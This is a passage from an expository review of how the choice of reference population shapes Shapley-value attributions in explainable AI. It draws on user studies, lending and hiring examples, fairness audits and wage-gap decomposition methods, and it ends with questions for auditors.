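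Watson's example of two patients, Bert and Ernie, raises the same concern. They have identical medical records and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert would rather eat less fat than give up bread and pasta, while Ernie would rather give up carbohydrates than meat. With references chosen to suit each man, Bert's attributions are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, while Ernie's are 43 and 67. Each explanation points toward the diet the man already preferred. Both explanations may be correct for the comparisons they use, and a doctor might well give the two men different advice. But Ernie would be wrong to conclude that his weight matters less than Bert's.

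Watson responds to the objection that his method invites confirmation bias. He says that the subspace a person wants may contain no records, and that results from only a few records will be unstable and should fail a statistical test. He adds that stating the choices openly makes manipulation harder. These precautions are useful, but someone could still try several well-populated subspaces and keep the one they like.

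He also proves that only his attributions satisfy both the usual axioms and a new one, which requires the references to give the asker the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that if some other set of references gave a higher reward, the asker must have specified the relevant subspace wrongly. So the theorem gives no independent reason to think the most rewarding references are the right ones.

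### Eight variants in front of fraud analysts

These arguments are about what people ought to find useful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an April 2026 audit by Inês Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tests what happens when people use attributions with different references. It is the only user study discussed here that varies the reference.

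The audit covers eight variants. Two use a single reference, either a record of zeros or an average record. Four are the random-baseline, separate-draws, uniform and conditional versions. The remaining two are closer to a foil. One generates counterfactuals with a different outcome, and the other, "filtered", draws real records whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although two-thirds already knew Shapley explanations. Participants saw the model's score and, except in control reviews, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked any explanation they saw as clear or confusing.

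The researchers also calculated the usual automatic scores. These measure, for example, how quickly the model's confidence rises when software restores the most important features first, how stable the attributions are under small changes to the case, and how far they concentrate on a few features. The filtered variant ranked first for restoring features, concentration and giving different explanations on the two sides of the decision boundary, but last for stability.

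The table shows odds ratios. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average over all explanations, so 0.68 means that the odds of a participant calling the explanation clear were 32 percent lower than average. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation.

| Variant | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average record | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
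| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Random-baseline | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Separate draws | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. For separate draws, the standard error is compatible with odds of a correct decision anywhere from about a fifth lower to about 70 percent higher. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-record variants. People who grow more confident without becoming more accurate may follow a model when they should overrule it, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as the main danger.

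None of the automatic scores predicted higher clarity or confidence ratings from participants. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were even associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The filtered variant had some of the best scores, but participants found it confusing.

This result counts against the idea that people want a foil. The clearest variant, separate draws, compares the case with records pieced together from unrelated people, and nobody would choose such records as a comparison. Its lead over the ordinary random-baseline version may not mean much, however, because the two produce similar attributions and their clarity estimates overlap.

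The interface may also have put the filtered variant at a disadvantage. All eight variants used the same interface, and nothing in the researchers' description suggests that it named the references. A reader of "Age value of 70 is high" cannot tell whether 70 is high for the population or for cases that the model rates as safe. An unnamed reference could easily confuse a reader who assumes an ordinary average. The audit also shows only how people react to different references that someone else picked. It does not test whether an explanation works better when the reference matches the reader's own question.

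Kumar and colleagues review earlier studies that give similar reasons for caution. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

### Contrasting the model's choice with a person's

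*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tests the foil more directly by changing the alternative with which an explanation contrasts a recommendation. The study did not use Shapley attributions or vary a set of references.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. For her, the AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that people do it indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation names resistance training as the exercise many people would choose, then discusses only flexibility, where pilates is better.

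To find the foil, the researchers trained a model on the choices of other laypeople and used it to predict the most likely wrong answer. They then compared the two exercises with a linear scoring rule fitted to an expert's judgements. For each factor, the difference is

$$w_i\,(g_i^{\text{pilates}} - g_i^{\text{resistance}})$$

where $w_i$ is the factor's weight and $g_i$ measures how well the exercise suits Natalie on that factor. This has the same form as a baseline Shapley attribution for a linear model, with the predicted human choice as the reference. Participants did not see the numbers. A language model turned the factors that differed into a short text.

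The analysis covers 628 people, each assigned at random to one of five conditions. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their condition provided, then five more alone. The last five measured what they had learned, after adjusting for the first five:

| Condition | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
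| Contrast with the participant's own choice, after they made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation. That contrast's advantage over one with a random foil was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was worth considering because it partly suited the person. Some of the benefit may also come from seeing two options, whatever the foil.

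The participant's own choice did no better as a foil than the predicted one, even though it should have been ideal. Timing complicates this comparison, because participants in the own-choice group heard the AI's criticism only after they had chosen. They felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding. If those feelings matter, a good guess at what someone expects may be more useful than asking them.

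A good foil did not protect people from bad advice. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 assisted questions, and participants followed its wrong suggestions 58 percent of the time whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the predicted foil. In those questions the foil was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, so the comparison made the wrong answer look good. A lender could likewise make a doubtful refusal look justified by comparing the applicant only with exceptionally strong borrowers.

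It was also easier to find a contrast for the task than for a loan decision. The seven exercises gave several alternatives to guess from. A lender knows that a declined applicant wanted approval, but has to guess whom the applicant has in mind as someone who would get it.

### What lawyers wanted to know

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a refused loan. European data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, and the researchers wanted to know which explanations would help people do so. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six. The study is useful for the reasons the experts gave, but it is too small to show how common each opinion is.

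The experts saw SHAP charts for the whole model. For the individual decision, they also saw two of three kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, counterfactual records that would get the loan, and if-then rules. The study compares these formats but does not vary the reference population behind the SHAP values, so it provides only indirect evidence about which reference to choose.

Most of the experts found the chart for the whole model unhelpful, because it contained nothing about the customer. Opinions of the individual SHAP chart were mixed. One expert called it "somewhat useful" and another found it too difficult. The counterfactuals helped more with understanding the decision, and a small majority thought that a customer could use them to contest it. But the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Their answers changed little with whether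 the model had been right to call the customer a high risk.

Their comments show that a person contesting a refusal may have several foils. One expert liked the counterfactuals because a customer could use them to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Suppose the lender recorded our applicant's debt ratio as 35 percent when it was 15 percent. The best reference is then the applicant's own corrected record, which scores 53 and would pass. The debt ratio receives the whole difference of −20. A comparison with just-passing applicants would instead make credit history the main reason, and the applicant might never think to check the debt figure.

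## What does the choice of reference do to comparisons between social groups?

Regulators and researchers often want to know whether a model treats whole groups, such as men and women, differently. If they look at the attribution to sex, the result depends heavily on the sex of the references, because baseline Shapley gives zero to any feature that has the same value in the explained case and the reference.

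### A model that hires only men

The moving company's cruder model returns 1 (hire) for every man and 0 (reject) for every woman. When we explain its output for a particular man, sex gets an attribution of 0 if we compare him with another man and 1 if we compare him with a woman. If the reference population is mixed, the attribution is the average over these comparisons, which is the share of women in that population. For a woman, the attribution is minus the share of men.

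| References | Attribution to sex, hired man | Attribution to sex, rejected woman |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0 | −1 |
| The actual applicants, 90% men | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Women only | 1 | 0 |

The hired man's 0.5 is the figure that Merrick and Taly report for IME, whose uniform draws make half the references female.

The model uses only sex, yet two entries in the table are zero. A zero is therefore evidence that a model ignores a feature only if we also know that the references differ from the case on that feature.

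The share of women among the applicants can also change while the rule stays the same. Suppose people learn that the company never hires women, and women's share of applications falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The hired man's attribution to sex falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Many analysts rank features by their average absolute attribution over all cases, which also falls, from 0.18 to about 0.02. Anyone tracking that average would think the company was improving. The few women who still apply would each get −0.99, so explaining only the successful applicants hides most of the effect.

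### Holding fixed what an applicant cannot change

A lender can also deliberately match the reference population to the applicant on something the applicant cannot change, such as the length of a credit history, to set that factor aside.

If the declined applicant's reference has the same four years of history, an income of $70,000 and a debt ratio of 28 percent, the reference score is 70 − 28 + 8 = 50, and the applicant's attributions are −10 for income, −7 for the debt ratio and 0 for credit history. They show how someone with an equally short history passed, which is more useful to a person planning a new application than being told about the missing years.

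The zero here comes from the choice of reference, so the lender could not cite it as proof that credit history played no part.

### Own group or whole population?

Matching on group membership also changes the attributions to other features, because groups differ in more than the feature that defines them. Suppose the lender's applicants come from two ethnic groups. Group A makes up 70 percent of applicants and has an average income of $56,000. Group B makes up the other 30 percent and averages $36,000. The average across all applicants is $50,000, as before. An applicant from group B earns $44,000, and the lender gives one point per $1,000 of income.

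| References | Average income | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|
| Group B only | $36,000 | +8 |
| All applicants | $50,000 | −6 |
| Group A only | $56,000 | −12 |

Income counts in this person's favour against their own group and against them in the whole population. By the rule for linear models, the two figures differ by the weight times the gap between the averages:

$$\phi_{\text{all}} = \phi_{\text{own}} + \beta\,(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_{\text{all}})$$

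Here that is −6 = 8 + (36 − 50). The difference in parentheses, −14, is the same for every member of group B. Comparing members within the group removes it and leaves only the differences between them.

The within-group figure helps explain why this applicant scored higher than others in group B. It would be a poor choice for a refusal letter, because the lender applies one pass mark to everybody, and a person told that their income helped might reasonably stop trying to raise it. The figure also leaves out any disadvantage the whole group shares. If employers underpay group B, the effect on credit scores is included in the −14.

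Comparing the person with all applicants shows where they stand among everyone who wants a loan. For the gap between the groups, the natural references are the members of the other group. If we explain every member of group B against every member of group A, income's average attribution is −20, meaning that income lowers group B's average score by 20 points relative to group A's. An auditor who then asks whether income predicts repayment well enough to justify those 20 points would need evidence other than the attribution.

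### Two people, one reference

Comparing two people's attributions can mislead an auditor when each attribution uses a different reference. Suppose a member of group A and a member of group B both earn $44,000, and the lender gives each of them 44 points for income. Measured against their own groups, the member of group A gets an attribution of −12 for income and the member of group B gets +8. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the group averages.

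Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly*, propose the consistent-baseline principle, which requires two people's attributions to use the same reference when we compare them. They look for models that reach the same decision about similar people for different reasons, for example by judging men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history. Tests that compare only approval rates or error rates cannot detect this.

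Their attributions come from integrated gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference to the case and credits each feature with the change in output its own movement causes along the way. In their example, one person earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. When each person is compared with their own group's average, the attributions to income are proportional to 10 and 7, so the person who earns more gets less credit for income. When both are compared with the first group's average, the attributions are proportional to 10 and 12.

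They also prove that a shared reference cancels out of the comparison. Write $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ for the two people's values of a feature, $b$ for the shared reference's value and $\beta$ for the model's slope, the amount by which the output rises per unit of the feature. If the slope is nearly constant, then

$$\beta(x - b) - \beta(\tilde{x} - b) = \beta(x - \tilde{x})$$

If the second person has a separate reference $\tilde{b}$, the difference gains an extra term, $\beta(\tilde{b} - b)$. With the incomes above and a slope of 1, the correct difference is −2 and the extra term is +5, so the auditor sees +3. For a linear model, baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, so the cancellation also holds exactly for baseline Shapley.

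The theorem assumes that the slope is about the same for both people, which already rules out a lender that values their incomes differently. Suppose a lender gives one point per $1,000 of income to applicants in group A and half a point to applicants in group B. Two applicants, one from each group, both earn $60,000, and both are compared with the same member of group A.

| Income of the shared reference | Attribution to income, applicant from A | Attribution to income, applicant from B |
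|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +10 | +7.5 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $70,000 | −10 | −7.5 |

The 7.5 is the average of the extra income's effect under group A's rule, which is 10, and its effect under group B's, which is 5. Integrated gradients gives the same figure. In the middle row, the income column doesn't show the difference in how the lender treats income, and the whole 30-point penalty is attributed to group membership. So a shared reference prevents a false alarm when a model treats two people alike, but the reported size of a real difference still depends on the reference chosen.

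### What happened when the principle went into a score

Popoola and Sheppard built a score on the principle. They pair each person with the most similar person from the other group who had the same actual outcome, such as repaying a loan, judging similarity only by the features they regard as legitimate financial ones. They calculate both people's attributions against the average of those who share the first person's group and outcome, scale both sets to the same length, and measure the distance between them. The score runs from 0, when the attributions are in identical proportions, to 1, when they are exactly opposed.

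They then trained neural networks on four datasets. The groups are men and women in the German credit and US census income data, and white and non-white applicants in the 2024 US mortgage data. The fourth dataset is artificial. They compared an ordinary network with five existing methods for making outcomes fairer and with a network trained to keep their own score low.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Five outcome-fairness methods | Trained on the score |
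|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Census income | 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Mortgages | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Artificial | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.62 | 0.28 |

(For the last network on the mortgage data, the paper's results table gives 0.16 but its text gives 0.26.) Making outcomes fairer did little to bring the explanations closer together, and on the census and artificial data some methods drove them further apart. The low scores in the last column are less surprising, since training had penalised that score. Accuracy fell modestly. On the census data, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner fell from 0.91 to 0.88.

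A high score is harder to interpret. Scaling the attributions to equal length discards their size, so tiny differences can look large. For example, two people might match the reference on everything except income, with one earning $100 more than the reference and the other $100 less. Under the lender's ordinary formula, which treats everyone alike, their income attributions are +0.1 and −0.1. Scaling turns these into +1 and −1, and the pair gets the worst possible score. Popoola and Sheppard say that how well the pairs match bounds the score that remains in a model without discrimination, but this pair matches almost perfectly.

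The artificial data suggest that this matters in practice. The true outcome depended only on financial features, which had the same distribution in both groups. The ordinary network predicted that outcome almost perfectly but still scored 0.29. Some of that score probably reflects imperfect pairs, or features outside the matching, rather than different standards for the two groups.

All the experiments use a shared reference, so they don't measure how much the principle improves an audit. Popoola and Sheppard leave SHAP for later work, and they acknowledge that experts may disagree about which features count as financial. Their reference is always the average for the first person's group, so swapping the two people changes it. The swap doesn't affect the gap between the two people's raw attributions in a linear model, but it can in other models, and the auditor then has to decide which group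 supplies the standard.

### Economists met the same problem in wage gaps

Demographers and economists have argued over the choice of reference for decades. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference in rates between two groups, such as death rates, into a part due to the groups' composition and a part due to different rates among comparable people. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version for average wages, without knowing of hers.

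Their method fits one pay formula to men and another to women. Write $\bar{X}_m$ and $\bar{X}_f$ for the groups' average characteristics and $\beta_m$ and $\beta_f$ for the weights in the two formulas. With men's pay as the standard, the gap in average wages is

$$\bar{Y}_m - \bar{Y}_f = (\bar{X}_m - \bar{X}_f)\,\beta_m + \bar{X}_f\,(\beta_m - \beta_f)$$

The first term is the "explained" part, which comes from differences in characteristics such as experience. The second is the "unexplained" part, which many researchers read as an estimate of discrimination. If women's pay is the standard instead, $\beta_f$ replaces $\beta_m$ in the first term and $\bar{X}_m$ replaces $\bar{X}_f$ in the second.

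Suppose men average 12 years of experience and women 10. Everybody starts at $10 an hour, and each year adds $1 for men and 50 cents for women. Men then average $22 and women $15.

| Standard | Explained by experience | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's pay formula | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Women's pay formula | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Average of the two | $1.50 | $5.50 |

Each row adds up to $7. In lecture notes, Oaxaca (2009) calls this an index number problem, after a difficulty in measuring inflation: the answer depends on whether we price last year's shopping basket or this year's.

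The last row follows Kitagawa, who averaged the two groups. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, prove that her method is the special case of the regression method where the outcome is yes or no and every characteristic is a category. Her average is also a Shapley value. The two players are experience and the pay formula, and we turn women's average pay into men's by changing one and then the other. Experience contributes $1 when it changes first and $2 when it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, $1.50.

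The choice of reference can greatly change how much of a pay gap is explained by differences in characteristics. In *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, Cotton (1988) used the 1980 US census to compare 21,341 white men, who earned a typical $7.48 an hour, with 2,785 black men, who earned $6.04. Differences in characteristics explained 51.5 percent of the gap in log pay when white men's pay was the standard, but only 4.6 percent when black men's pay was. Education accounts for part of this change. White men had about a year and a half more schooling, and each year raised pay by roughly 7.6 percent for white men and 4.3 percent for black men, so the same difference in schooling explains more of the gap at the white rate.

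Cotton objected to both standards because, if underpaying one group subsidises overpaying the other, neither group's current pay is what a market without discrimination would offer. He blended the two formulas in proportion to the groups' shares of the male workforce, about 90 percent and 9 percent, and got an explained share of 49.1 percent. The blend also rests on strong assumptions, as he admits, and the result is close to 51.5 percent mostly because white men's pay gets 90 percent of the weight.

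Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, explains that taking men's pay as the norm assumes women are underpaid, while taking women's pay as the norm assumes men are overpaid. He adds that the choice of method and explanatory variables in effect defines what a researcher means by discrimination. If the researcher compares men and women within the same occupation, any discrimination that keeps women out of well-paid occupations is not counted in the unexplained part of the pay gap. A Shapley attribution with matched references can leave out such discrimination in the same way.

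He also describes a problem much like using zero as a reference. Suppose men earn $20 without a degree and $30 with one, while women earn $18 and $24, and half the women have degrees. With men's pay as the standard, the unexplained gap is $4. If graduates are coded as 1, unequal returns to a degree contribute +$2 of it and the starting wage the other $2. If non-graduates are coded as 1, education contributes −$2 and the starting wage $6. The total is the same, but the sign of education's contribution depends on which group is coded as 1.

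The comparison with Shapley attributions is limited because wage researchers fit a separate formula for each group and ask how much the formulas differ, whereas an attribution explains one model that applies to everyone. If that model is linear and has no field for group membership, the features account for the entire gap between the groups' average scores, leaving no unexplained part. The weights may still be unfair. The unexplained part of a wage gap also needs careful interpretation, because it includes the effects of anything the researcher failed to measure. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes this about its own results.

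### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor given attributions as evidence about groups should first ask for the reference itself, including how many people in it come from each group. "A random sample of applicants" is too vague for the men-only model, because it doesn't give the share of women in the sample, which equals the hired man's attribution to sex.

The developer should then justify that reference by the question the audit is meant to answer. To find out whether a model uses sex, the auditor has to include people of the other sex among the references, preferably ones who are otherwise similar. To find out which features lower group B's scores, the auditor should draw the references from group A. To explain refusals, the auditor should use people who passed, and should use the same references for both applicants when comparing two who were refused.

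A biased choice of background data can make an attribution misleading, so the auditor should also ask for results under alternatives the auditor picked in advance. The person's own group, the other group and the whole population are a reasonable minimum. An attribution that moves from +8 to −6 is not an error in itself, but the developer should be able to explain the change, as the groups' average incomes do in the lending example.

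No set of references will reveal everything. If a model has no sex field, sex gets no attribution, but other features may still stand in for it. The auditor therefore also needs each group's approval and error rates. If the model has a sex field, the auditor also needs to see its output when only that field is changed. For the men-only model, this check takes one run, and the output changes from 1 to 0.
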